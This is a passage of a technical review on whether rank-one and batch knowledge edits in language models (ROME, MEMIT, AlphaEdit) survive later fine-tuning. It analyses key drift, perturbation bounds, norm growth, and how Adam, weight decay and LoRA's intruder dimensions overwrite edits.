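Their activation measurements also suggest that relative size matters. In GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2, fine-tuning changed the activations more than editing did at every layer, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. Edits that fine-tuning erased had changed the activations less than edits that survived. Each group contained only 20 prompts. The activations also included the effects of all earlier layers, so the comparison does not isolate Fk'.

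A perpendicular change leaves the edit in place but can still promote a competing answer. Katz and colleagues show that the error vector at the top of the model is mainly the negative of the target token's embedding. A gradient step therefore pushes the output of the MLP's second matrix towards the training target. Edit-specific drift instead removes part of r and moves the output back towards its old value.

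The answer a model gives after losing an edit may therefore be a clue to the cause. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, an edit had changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". In another, an edit from "India" to "Poland" reverted to "India". The return to "India" fits edit-specific drift better, while "London" fits overwriting or shared drift better, but nobody has tested this reading by measuring the terms separately.

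### Key drift and retained strength

For a one-fact edit that hits its target exactly, edit-specific drift equals −(1 − s)r, where s = q·k' is the retained strength. The key can also move in a way that raises s above 1, which makes the edit stronger than intended.

The three-dimensional example shows how much the read vector matters. Suppose the key first moves by (0, 0, −0.1), and then, in a separate case, by (−1, 0, 0):

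| Edit | s after drift (0, 0, −0.1) | s after drift (−1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm | 0.998 | 0.70 |
| ROME | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Projection onto third axis | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Projection that removes only the first axis | 0.98 | 1.00 |

ROME and the projection onto the third axis lose much of their effect when the key moves slightly along the quiet direction, but almost none when it moves ten times as far along the busy one. The minimum-norm edit does the opposite. The edit in the last row more closely resembles AlphaEdit in Llama 3 8B, where AlphaEdit's projection removes only a few dozen busy directions. This edit is robust to both drifts in the example, so the 0.50 in the row above is not a forecast for AlphaEdit.

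The worst case follows from the length of q, which is 1 / (‖k*‖ cos φ):

|1 − s| ≤ (‖k' − k*‖ / ‖k*‖) / cos φ

where φ is again the angle between q and k*. In the example, 1 / cos φ is 1 for the minimum-norm edit, 12.5 for ROME and 15.8 for the projection onto the third axis. Drift equal to 1% of the key's length can therefore remove at most 1%, 12.5% and 15.8% of these edits respectively.

The typical loss depends on how the drift is distributed. If the drift has mean zero and second-moment matrix Σ, the root-mean-square loss is √(q·Σq). In the next table, proportional drift is typically a tenth the size of ordinary keys in each direction, and uniform drift typically has size 0.1 in every direction.

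| Edit | Typical loss, proportional drift | Typical loss, uniform drift |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm | 30% | 3% |
| ROME | 4% | 39% |
| Projection onto third axis | 5% | 50% |
| Projection that removes only the first axis | 10% | 10% |

If drift is proportional to ordinary use, ROME has the smallest typical loss of any edit that hits the target exactly, because the quantity it minimises is then the loss from drift. If drift is equally large in every direction, the minimum-norm edit is best. The better method therefore depends on how drift from later training is spread across directions, which the editing formulas do not take into account. These results are derived here and assume that the edit matrix itself remains intact.

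#### How far keys move in practice

Wu taught a language model with 125 billion backbone parameters to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, and measured how far the inputs to its MLP blocks drifted. These inputs are not the keys that enter W, which arise one step later inside the block. When one LoRA adapter kept training, the inputs for unrelated maths problems had moved by 73% of their original size in the median layer after all seven languages. With a fresh adapter for each language, merged afterwards, they had moved by 44%.

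Changes from successive rounds partly cancelled each other out. At the model's final layer, the squared total drift on maths and code inputs was 39% to 56% of the sum of the squared changes from the individual rounds. Adding up the drift from separate training stages would therefore overestimate the total.

Drift on general text is also a poor guide to how much newly learned material a model forgets. Across the methods Wu compared, forgetting followed drift on the learned tasks' own inputs (rank correlation 0.85), not drift on the general maths and code inputs. In a second experiment, with Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.71. Wu studied trained tasks rather than weight edits, but the results are a good reason to track the key of each edited fact directly.

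### Evidence from other mismatched keys

Nobody has published measurements of s before and after fine-tuning for the editing methods compared here. The closest work is on rewording and translating prompts, which gives an intact edit a different key from the one it was built for.

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) used plain statements to edit several facts about the same subject in Qwen2.5 7B, then asked the model for those facts in questions and instructions. They measured the length of Δ(k' − k*), which is edit-specific drift, except that here the key changes because of new wording rather than later training. The length averaged 26.1 with MEMIT's usual formula and 17.4 when they replaced C with the identity matrix.

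The keys for different wordings had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, which Liu and colleagues describe as a minimal change. But if two keys are equally long, the difference between them is 40% to 49% as long as either key. Cosine similarity gives s directly only for a minimum-norm edit, where s is the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the keys' lengths. For ROME, a cosine of 0.9 is compatible with either almost no loss or complete loss.

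Whether a deviation of 26.1 changes the answer depends on how much error the later layers tolerate. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the value v* and found the largest amount at which the model still gave the new answer more than 90% of the time. This limit averaged 92.9 for single-fact edits but only 23.3 when one value had to serve several facts about the same subject. A deviation of 26.1 would therefore break a typical edit of the second kind but not a typical single-fact edit.

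If rewording changed keys along each direction in proportion to that direction's ordinary use, the formula with C should have given the smaller deviation. It gave the larger one, which suggests that rewording changes keys along little-used directions by more than that proportion. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two formulas can deliver different shares of the residual and the comparison does not correct for this.

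The measurements are more reliable than the accompanying proof. The proof assumes that KᵀC⁻¹(k' − k*) is close to zero, where K holds the edited keys. For a one-fact edit, this quantity is proportional to q·(k' − k*), so the assumption would make the deviation vanish instead of explaining why it is large.

In a batch of edits, a changed key can also trigger the residuals of other facts. For MEMIT edits made in English, Verma and colleagues found that these unwanted responses were four to five times as strong as the intended ones for German keys, and eight to twenty times as strong for Hindi and Urdu keys. Key drift in a large batch could therefore mix up edits as well as weaken them, although fine-tuning may shift keys much less than a change of language does.

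A low-rank edit can also interfere strongly with other keys. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes an edit as UVᵀ and bounds its effect on a protected key z by ‖U‖ ‖Vᵀz‖. The size of U and V and how closely V lines up with z matter more than the number of columns. For a one-fact edit the bound is exact, since the effect has length ‖r‖ |q·z|.

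The bound describes what an edit does to other facts, but the same algebra applies to what later training does to an edit. Wu states this for any weight change: the effect on old keys depends on how strongly they project onto the change's singular vectors and on the singular values, whatever the rank. In the notation used here,

‖Fk'‖² = Σ σⱼ² (bⱼ·k')²

where σⱼ and bⱼ are the singular values and right singular vectors of F. A rank-one update whose b points along k' can do more damage than a full-rank update that mostly avoids it.

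### How later layers change the result

Even if the layer's output stayed the same, later layers might use it differently after training. Let N be the computation from the edited layer's output to the answer before later training, and N' the same computation afterwards. If the output changes from y to y', the change in the answer scores is

N'(y') − N(y) = [N(y') − N(y)] + [N'(y') − N(y')]

The first bracket is the effect of the layer's changed output, and the second is the effect of everything else that has changed, including later layers and information from other tokens. Wu gives the equivalent split for a single transformer block.

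Verma and colleagues provide evidence that retained strength alone does not secure the answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give facts similar internal representations in different languages, then made ROME edits in English and tested them in the other languages:

| Test language | q·k before and after alignment | Edit success before and after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 72.6% → 61.2% |
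| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 49.6% → 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 46.7% → 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 33.6% → 39.5% |

After alignment, far more of the English edit reached the other languages, but success rose clearly only for Urdu and Chinese and fell for German. Verma and colleagues attribute this mainly to the residuals. An edit made directly in the other language would have needed a residual with a component perpendicular to the English residual and about 0.9 times as long. The alignment training also lowered accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test by 4 to 8 points, so some of the weak results may reflect general damage to the model.

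Fine-tuning could create a similar mismatch within one language if it changes how later layers use the old residual. The mismatch would probably be smaller in this case, because the prompt stays the same and the later layers start out compatible with the edit. The distance between the delivered and required outputs may predict behaviour only weakly, since its rank correlation with the shortfall in performance was only 0.11 to 0.22 in the translation experiments.

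The relation is exact at the end of the model, where the output matrix turns the final hidden state into token scores. Wu shows that if later training leaves this matrix unchanged, the score gap between two answers changes by the dot product of the final state's drift with the difference between the two answers' rows in the matrix. A small drift along this difference can therefore reverse the ranking, even though a large drift perpendicular to it would leave the gap unchanged.

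### A procedure for measuring the terms

The following steps are derived from the equations above, and no published study has tested them as a whole.

1. Save the original, edited and trained matrices for every edited layer. Subtraction gives Δ and F. Merge any LoRA adapter into the weights first.
2. Record each edited fact's key at the last token of the subject's name, in the edited model and again after training. Use the prompts of the final test, since the key varies with the wording.
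3. Record the keys of some unedited facts in the same way, and the keys of a sample of tokens from the fine-tuning data.
4. Compute the three terms for each fact and check that they add up to the change in the layer's output. Divide their lengths by the length of r to compare facts.
5. Run the trained model again with the layer's old output, (W + Δ)k*, substituted at the subject's last token. If the new answer returns, the damage came from the layer's output. If it doesn't, look at later layers and other tokens.

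In the last step, one can also subtract the terms from the output one at a time to see which one suppresses the answer. For an edit to several layers, the analysis should start with the earliest edited layer, because a changed output there alters the keys in the layers above.

| Quantity | When it is available | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| k*·Cₜk*, the key's overlap with the fine-tuning keys | Before training | Which facts risk more direct overwriting, for any editing method |
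| ‖q‖ ‖k*‖ | Before training | The largest possible loss for a given relative key drift |
| q·k' | After a short trial run | The share of an intact edit that the layer still delivers |
| ‖Fk'‖ / ‖r‖ | After training | The size of direct overwriting relative to the edit |
| ‖W(k' − k*)‖, for edited and unedited facts | After training | Whether the edited facts' keys suffer unusual drift |

A batch edit has no single read vector that describes its response, so one can replace q·k' with r·Δk' / ‖r‖². This measures the part of the response along the intended residual, and the rest counts as interference from other facts. Edits by MEMIT or AlphaEdit may also start below full strength, so the value after training should be compared with the value just after editing.

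The final prediction requires the fact's margin, the gap in log-probability between the new answer and its strongest competitor. A fact with a small margin can fail after a small change in the layer's output. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, found that estimating how the margin responds to small changes and extrapolating to the whole training run can fail badly.

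In one study, researchers fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA and measured how each fact's margin responded to small weight changes. A linear model predicted the effect of further small changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but all five of their preregistered forecasts of forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the linear model.

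Su and Zhang had more success with an upper bound on the probability of forgetting that allows for changes in the margin's sensitivity during training. The bound held in all 112 conditions they tested, but it is low only for facts whose margin is large compared with those changes. Their method also requires plain gradient descent. With Adam, responses stopped scaling linearly after about ten steps, so anyone forecasting from a short trial run should repeat it at several points in training.

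## What perturbation theorems guarantee and where they stop

Let M = W + Δ be the edited matrix and F the change that later training makes to it. Matrix perturbation theorems bound how far the singular values and singular vectors of M can move, whatever F looks like. Computing these bounds requires only the singular values of M and the spectral norm ‖F‖, whereas measuring the three sources of change requires the trained weights and the fact's keys.

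### Weyl's inequality and the gap

Weyl's inequality covers the singular values:

|σᵢ(M + F) − σᵢ(M)| ≤ ‖F‖ for every i

An update of norm 2 therefore moves no singular value by more than 2.

Singular vectors have no such unconditional protection. Davis and Kahan proved a bound for the eigenvectors of symmetric matrices, and Wedin extended it to singular vectors. If θ is the angle between the top singular vector before and after the update, then

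sin θ ≤ ‖F‖ / (σ₁ − σ₂')

where σ₂' is the second singular value after the update. Nobody knows σ₂' before training, so O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013), in *Random Perturbation of Low Rank Matrices*, also give a version that uses the gap δ = σ₁ − σ₂ of the original matrix:

sin θ ≤ 2‖F‖ / δ

This bound follows from Weyl's inequality, which gives σ₂' ≤ σ₂ + ‖F‖. The old denominator is therefore at least δ − ‖F‖, which is at least δ/2 if δ ≥ 2‖F‖. If δ < 2‖F‖, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the bound holds for any angle.

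The gap matters because the top right singular vector is the input direction that the matrix stretches most. If the matrix stretches a second direction almost as much, a small update can make some mixture of the two the most stretched direction.

Suppose an edit's direction has singular value 20, the next singular value is 12, and later training adds an update of norm 2. The bound on the sine of the rotation angle is 2 × 2 / 8 = 0.5, so the direction turns by at most 30 degrees. The first form of the theorem gives a tighter bound. By Weyl's inequality, σ₂' is at most 14, so the sine is at most 2/6 and the angle is at most 19.5 degrees. Even this exceeds the worst case for a two-by-two matrix with rows (20, 0) and (0, 12), where the most damaging update of norm 2 has rows (−1, 1.73) and (1.73, 1) and turns the top direction by 15 degrees.

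If the next singular value is 19.5 instead of 12, the gap is 0.5 and the bound is 8. A sine never exceeds 1, so the theorem then gives no information. O'Rourke and colleagues show with a small example that a small update can turn singular vectors far when the gap is small, so the problem does not come from a weak proof. Their matrix has the rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99), and the update has the rows (−0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01), with a norm of about 0.014. After the update, the singular values are still 1.01 and 0.99, but both singular vectors have turned by 45 degrees.

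The theorem also bounds how far a subspace can rotate. For the space spanned by the top j singular vectors, the sine of the largest principal angle is at most 2‖F‖ / (σⱼ − σⱼ₊₁), so gaps among the top j singular values don't affect the bound. With singular values 20, 19.5 and 12 and an update of norm 2, the theorem gives no useful bound for the first vector alone, but the plane spanned by the first two turns by at most about 32 degrees.

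For one singular vector further down the spectrum, the relevant gap is the distance to the nearest singular value on either side (Bhardwaj and Vu, 2023, *Matrix Perturbation*). This distance is usually tiny in a large matrix. In Llama 3 8B, W has 4,096 singular values, so the average gap between neighbours is less than 1/4,000 of the largest singular value. At that spacing, the bound guarantees nothing once the norm of the update exceeds about 1/8,000 of the largest singular value.

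### Random updates and training updates

The theorems must cover the worst update of a given norm, and a random update is rarely close to that. O'Rourke and colleagues simulated a 400-by-400 matrix of rank 2, with a largest singular value of 200 and a gap of 8 between its two nonzero singular values, and added random entries of +1 or −1. Such noise has a norm of about 40, so the classical bound on the sine of the angle between the original and perturbed top singular vectors is 10, which is useless because a sine can't exceed 1. In the simulation, the sine was almost always below 0.2.

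The noise E does little because a rank-2 matrix uses only two input and two output directions, and E must line up with these directions to turn them. For fixed unit vectors u and v, u·Ev is typically about 1, even though the norm of E is 40. O'Rourke and colleagues used this idea to prove a tighter bound for low-rank matrices with random noise. When σ₁ is large, their bound needs a much smaller gap than the classical one. Like the classical bound, it is uninformative for the simulated matrix, because one of its terms, ‖E‖² / (σ₁δ), already equals 1 there.

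*Unperturbed* (Eldridge, Belkin and Wang, 2017) studies the same interaction without requiring randomness. It shows that for a symmetric matrix with an eigenvector u, a perturbation H often shifts the eigenvalue by about u·Hu, which can be far less than ‖H‖. It also proves that, for any H, if |x·Hx| is at most h for every unit vector x in the span of the top eigenvectors, none of the corresponding eigenvalues falls by more than h.

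The standard first-order formulas do the same for singular values. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the left and right singular vectors of M, a small update shifts σ₁ by about a₁·Fb₁ and tilts b₁ towards b₂ by about

(σ₁ a₁·Fb₂ + σ₂ a₂·Fb₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

radians. For the damaging update in the two-by-two example this gives 12.4 degrees, against a true value of 15.

These formulas also show why results for random noise don't carry over to training. With plain gradient steps, F = −η Σ gₜkₜᵀ, so σ₁ shifts by −η Σ (a₁·gₜ)(b₁·kₜ). In a random update, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. In training, the terms can add up, because many tokens have keys with large components along the same busy directions and the errors keep pointing the same way until the model has learned the new pattern. A low-rank update can also concentrate its whole norm in a few directions. W has full rank, which violates the other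 assumption of the tighter theorem. Only the worst-case bound is therefore safe to use before training, but after training it is better to calculate the actual rotation from the weights.

### Whether edits stand out in the spectrum

The theorems limit how far later updates can rotate the singular directions of the edited matrix, so they apply to an edit only if it lies along those directions. We can check whether it does by using the same theorem and treating W as a perturbation of the edit. A one-fact edit Δ = r qᵀ has a single nonzero singular value, its norm ‖Δ‖, and the angle between q and the top right singular vector of the edited matrix has a sine of at most 2‖W‖ / ‖Δ‖. This bound is informative only if the edit has more than twice the norm of W. A smaller edit can still lie along the top singular direction if it barely overlaps with W. For instance, if Wq = 0 and Wᵀr = 0, the edit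 only needs a larger norm than W.

Youssef and colleagues tested this on single edits. Besides the near-perfect match for ROME in GPT-2 XL, they found that the edit in GPT-J had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the top component and 0.45 with the second. In Llama 3, the next three components matched the edit better than the top one. They also removed the top components from every edited matrix, up to 15 for ROME and 60 for MEMIT, and checked whether the model went back to predicting the same next token as the unedited model. The table gives the best result for each combination and the number of components removed to reach it.

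| Method | Model | Components removed | Original output restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 11 | 95% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 14 | 80% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 63% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 54 | 75% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 55% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 475 | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,162 | 64% |

The result for ROME does not extend to AlphaEdit. The removal took out 30% of the 1,600 components in GPT-2 XL's matrix and 53% of the 4,096 in Llama 3's, which hardly shows that the edit lies in the top directions. In a second test, Youssef and colleagues trained the other weights of a model to name the new answer from the edited weights alone. This worked for 99% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 96% in Llama 3, but for only 2% and 3% of AlphaEdit edits.

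They attribute the difference to AlphaEdit's projection, which makes edits less pronounced. AlphaEdit also spreads each edit over five matrices, and its ridge term limits the length of the read vector. In Llama 3, where the projection removes only a few dozen directions, these two features seem at least as likely to explain the difference.

A comparison in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) helps separate the explanations, because MEMIT also spreads its edits over several layers but uses no projection. Jiang, Chen and colleagues made 100 edits with each method and then removed the dominant singular components. The figures are the share of edited facts for which the next token again matched the unedited model's.

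| Method | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | Mistral 7B, CounterFact | Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | Mistral 7B, zsRE | Llama 3 8B, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95% | 84% | 79% | 97% | 79% |
| MEMIT | 83% | 63% | 61% | 98% | 57% |
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 55% | 51% | 98% | 44% |

On CounterFact, most of the difference between ROME and AlphaEdit also appears between ROME and MEMIT, so AlphaEdit's projection can't account for all of it. The model and dataset also matter a lot. For zsRE edits in Mistral, removing the dominant components worked almost perfectly for all three methods.

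For a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, the gap theorem is worth applying, and it requires measuring only the distance between the first two singular values. For the same edit in Llama 3, the relevant gap lies below a group of perhaps fifteen directions. An AlphaEdit edit in Llama 3 is spread through so much of the spectrum that the theorem offers no useful guarantee, though the edit may still survive later training.

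### Condition numbers and repeated edits

Research on editing has mostly used perturbation theory to study the damage that many edits do to the rest of the model, rather than whether edits survive later updates. In these studies the edits are the perturbation, and nobody fine-tunes the model afterwards.

The best-known example is PRUNE, from *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper asks how much the key of an old fact, with Wk = v, would have to change for the edited matrix to still produce v. Its upper bound on this change grows with the matrix's condition number, σmax / σmin, which measures how much small errors can be amplified when working back from a value to a key. In Llama 2 7B, the condition number rose rapidly with more CounterFact edits. The smallest singular value hardly changed, so the growth came from the largest. The next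 table shows the largest singular value of the summed edits. MEND, the third method, trains a separate network to turn gradients into edits.

| Method | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

Identical edits would add up in full, while edits with perpendicular inputs and outputs would leave the largest singular value at the size of the largest single edit. MEMIT's jump also required the later edits themselves to be large. By the triangle inequality, its last hundred edits must have had an average norm of at least 9.1, which is more than the norm of the first ten edits added together.

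PRUNE leaves W alone and shrinks the sum of the edits. If a singular value of the sum is larger than W's largest singular value, PRUNE replaces it with W's largest singular value plus the logarithm of the ratio between the two. For example, if W's largest singular value were 10, a value of 935 would become about 14.5 with natural logarithms. After 100 zsRE edits to Llama 2 with MEMIT, performance on other tasks had dropped almost to zero, but with PRUNE it stayed close to the unedited model's. Edit success also declined less with PRUNE, so the summed edits were evidently much larger than they needed to be to produce the new answers.

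The role of the condition number itself is less certain. A transformer multiplies a given key by the edited matrix and never works back from a value to a key. For an unchanged key, the error is Δk, whose length is at most ‖Δ‖ ‖k‖, and this bound does not involve the condition number. The proof also assumes that k is the shortest key that produces v, which real keys need not be. Because the smallest singular value barely moved, the experiments cannot separate harm caused by the condition number from harm caused by edits that have grown too large.

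### Norm growth

In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 successive edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four methods, including ROME, MEMIT and MEND. The Frobenius norm of the edited matrices rose in every case. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, the model's internal vectors shrank in the layers after the edit, to about half their original length by layer 40.

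Weight norms can grow without harming the model. Gupta and colleagues found that norms also rose when Llama 2 7B went through full fine-tuning, LoRA and continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, with no loss of performance. They suggest that this is because all the matrices grow together, whereas editing enlarges only a few.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, derive the growth for minimum-norm edits:

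‖W_new‖² = ‖W_old‖² + (‖v*‖² − ‖Wk*‖²) / ‖k*‖²

The norm of the matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In the two-dimensional toy layer, the squared length is 5 for the old value (2, 1), 20 for the new value (2, 4), and 2 for the key. The minimum-norm edit therefore raises the squared norm of the matrix from 5 to 12.5. Liu and colleagues found that larger weights led the search for v* to produce longer values, which enlarged the weights further. They argue that this loop makes the norm grow exponentially, and their measurements on Llama 3 and GPT-J fit an exponential curve well.

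Other measurements suggest that the exponential phase does not last. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, made 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, in batches of 100. The norm of the matrix in layer 3 rose 53-fold over the first 2,000 edits, from 105.5 to 5,590, but less than fourfold over the next 8,000.

Both teams broke the pattern with simple constraints. Liu and colleagues rescaled every v* to a fixed length measured on the unedited model. After all 20,877 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, 98% of the edits succeeded, compared with 66% for AlphaEdit and 50% for PRUNE, which is about chance level. PRUNE evidently delays the damage but doesn't prevent it. Zhang and colleagues instead removed any part of an edit that read from or wrote to the dominant singular directions of the original matrix. This limited the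 norm in GPT-J to 163.5 and raised MEMIT's success on 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 from 0.1% to 83%.

They protect these directions because the model's general abilities depend on them. When they rebuilt Llama 3's MLP matrices from only the strongest components, which made up 5% of the sum of the singular values, the model kept about 63% of its performance on language tasks. During 2,000 MEMIT edits, the dominant directions slowly rotated until they were almost perpendicular to the originals, and by then the model had collapsed. These results do not conflict with the finding that ROME edits stand out in the edited matrix, because a large enough edit can create a new dominant direction even if it avoids the old ones.

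None of these results shows how fast fine-tuning erases an edit. By the gap theorem alone, an oversized edit has a more secure direction because its gap to the rest of the spectrum is larger, but the model may no longer work after such an edit.

### From directions to answers

The usefulness of a bound on rotation depends on how much rotation the edit can tolerate, which in turn depends on the angle φ between the edit's read vector and the key. If later training turns the read vector a further θ away from the key and changes nothing else about the edit, the response is multiplied by cos(φ + θ) / cos φ. For a minimum-norm edit, φ is zero, so a rotation of 30 degrees leaves 87% of the response. In the three-dimensional example, the ROME edit had φ = 85.4 degrees, so a rotation of only 2 degrees would remove 43% of its response, and 5 degrees would reverse its sign. A 30-degree bound would therefore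 be useful for the minimum-norm edit but almost useless for the ROME edit.

Other components of the matrix can make up for such a loss, so a rotation, even one measured after fine-tuning, doesn't prove that an edit is gone. In O'Rourke and colleagues' example, both singular vectors turned by 45 degrees, but no output changed by more than 1.4% of the length of its key. When two singular values are nearly equal, their singular vectors can rotate freely while the matrix still gives almost the same outputs. Once the weights are available, it is better to check the length of Fk' than the rotation.

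An unchanged direction does not prove that an edit survived either. Each theorem covers only one matrix, not the key that reaches it or the layers that use its output. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the unedited layers of Llama 2, F was zero in every edited matrix, so the theorems correctly guarantee zero rotation, but many edits still failed.

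## How full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation and reinforcement learning differ in what they overwrite

The perturbation bounds use only the size of F, but its direction also matters and depends on the training method. Cheng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning removed more edits than LoRA or DoRA, and differences in how each method builds F may help explain why.

### Full fine-tuning with Adam

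A plain gradient step changes a weight matrix's output only for inputs with a component in the span of the training keys. Most developers instead use Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Shiromani (2026) notes in *What a Weight Update Buys* that this makes each weight's step about as large as the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small.

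This rescaling takes F out of the span. Suppose the only training key is (2, 1). Every row of a plain gradient step is then a multiple of (2, 1), so the response to the perpendicular key (1, −2) stays the same. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every row becomes a multiple of (1, 1). The dot product of (1, 1) with the perpendicular key is −1, so the response to that key changes. A tenth of the step's squared length lies along (1, −2), a direction absent from the training data.

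Adam does not change a weight whose gradient is always exactly zero. This would protect a null space that lined up with individual entries of the key, but the directions AlphaEdit keeps are eigenvectors, which generally mix many entries. Adam's averaging of gradients gives some protection. With its usual settings, a gradient that changes sign at every step moves its weight by only about 5% of the learning rate each time, and these moves cancel. The leak is therefore worst where the gradient is small but consistent. Its size in a real layer has to be measured, for example by comparing the length of Fq with ‖F‖ ‖q‖.

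Very long training spreads changes more widely. Shiromani found that stretches of 30,000 or more pretraining steps changed a 7B model's predictions on prose about as much as random weight changes of the same size did. A simple model of noisy gradient descent explains this, because the noise eventually builds up equally in all directions that receive any gradient, although little-used directions take longer to reach that level.

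### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks the weights in every direction, whatever the data contains. In AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models, the decay multiplies every weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay coefficient at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the factor is 0.999999. After 10,000 steps, this shrinks the weights, and any edit they contain, by about 1%. Halving the edit would take about 693,000 steps, so we can ignore weight decay in ordinary fine-tuning.

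During long continued pretraining at a learning rate of 0.0001, 100,000 steps of weight decay would leave only 37% of an edit. Gradients from the training data counteract this shrinkage only in the directions the data uses, so restricting an edit to unused directions becomes a disadvantage. LoRA avoids the problem because it freezes the edited matrix and applies decay only to the added matrices.

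### LoRA's random input matrix

LoRA's change is F = cBA, where c is a fixed scale. The matrix A reads the key and B writes the output, so F responds only to the part of a key that lies in the span of A's rows. A starts with random entries and B starts at zero. If G is the ordinary gradient, the sum of the products g kᵀ over the training tokens, the first plain step changes B by −ηcGAᵀ and leaves A alone. This gives

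F = −ηc² G AᵀA

A full fine-tuning step would be −ηG. LoRA's extra factor AᵀA mixes the training keys with random directions. Take a single training token with key k, and another key of the same length perpendicular to k. With LoRA of rank m, the response to the second key typically changes by 1/√m times as much as the response to k, which is 25% at rank 16 and 6% at rank 256. The sign of this change is random. LoRA can therefore disturb a fact in either direction even when its key is perpendicular to the training keys.

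Later steps also train A, but plain gradient descent adds only combinations of training keys to its rows, so the random starting values remain. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, tracked rank-16 adapters in eight Llama and Qwen models. With the usual start, the adapters' input directions generally rotated less than their output directions, which is consistent with the input side still depending on its random start. When they reversed the start, with B random and A zero, the input side rotated more. The algebra implies that this reversed start would keep F within the span of the training keys under plain gradient descent, although Adam would still move it outside that span.

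### Intruder dimensions

LoRA also changes a matrix's singular vectors distinctively, by introducing what *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) calls intruder dimensions. An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a threshold ε. Such a vector can exist even though the original vectors span the whole space, because it can have a small component along each of them. With 4,096 perpendicular vectors, the largest similarity can be as low as 1/64.

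The algorithm computes the SVD of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. It takes the strongest singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix, usually ten, and counts those whose similarity to every original singular vector is below ε. It then adds up the counts over all the model's matrices. The published version compares left singular vectors, so it detects new output directions.

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruder dimensions in LLaMA 2 7B fine-tuned on maths or code, LLaMA 7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, and RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, fine-tuned on six classification tasks. LoRA produced intruder dimensions in LLaMA 2 at ranks up to at least 256, whereas full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. At rank 2,048, LoRA trained on maths produced none either. The random initialization of LoRA's matrix A does not seem to be the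 main cause, because changing the random seed made no difference and training matrix B alone produced fewer intruder dimensions.

To test whether these directions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues found the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix and multiplied its singular value by a factor between 0 and 1. In LLaMA 2 fine-tuned on maths at rank 256, a factor of 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. In RoBERTa fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions, a factor of 0.7 also removed a third of the forgetting, with no loss of accuracy. Shrinking an original singular vector of similar strength instead made forgetting worse. The intruder dimensions therefore contribute to forgetting, and they can be weakened with little loss on the new task.

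The damage accumulates over successive tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa with LoRA on six tasks in turn. After each task, they merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. Every task added new intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. After a single task, LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, though high learning rates could reverse this.

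These experiments measured losses in general language ability and in performance on earlier tasks, so they do not show that intruder dimensions erase edits. As with any update, the damage to a fact depends on how closely its key aligns with the intruder dimension's input vector.

#### A rank-one edit as an intruder dimension

A rank-one edit can itself create an intruder dimension. If r qᵀ is much larger than the original matrix, the strongest left singular vector of the edited matrix points almost along r. This vector is an intruder if r resembles none of the original left singular vectors. In the two-dimensional toy layer, the edit with r = (0, 3) makes the second axis the strongest output direction, but this doesn't create an intruder because that axis was already a singular vector of W.

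This test needs only two SVDs per edited matrix, but none of the editing studies discussed here ran it, and Shuttleworth and colleagues examined only fine-tuned matrices. ROME edits in GPT-2 XL are the most likely to pass. Youssef and colleagues found them almost parallel to the strongest component of the edited matrix, but did not compare that component with all the original ones. A typical AlphaEdit edit in Llama 3 would probably fail the test because it does not stand out among the strongest components.

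Someone who shrinks intruder dimensions after fine-tuning may also weaken the edit if they compare the fine-tuned model with the unedited one. Comparing it with the edited model avoids this.

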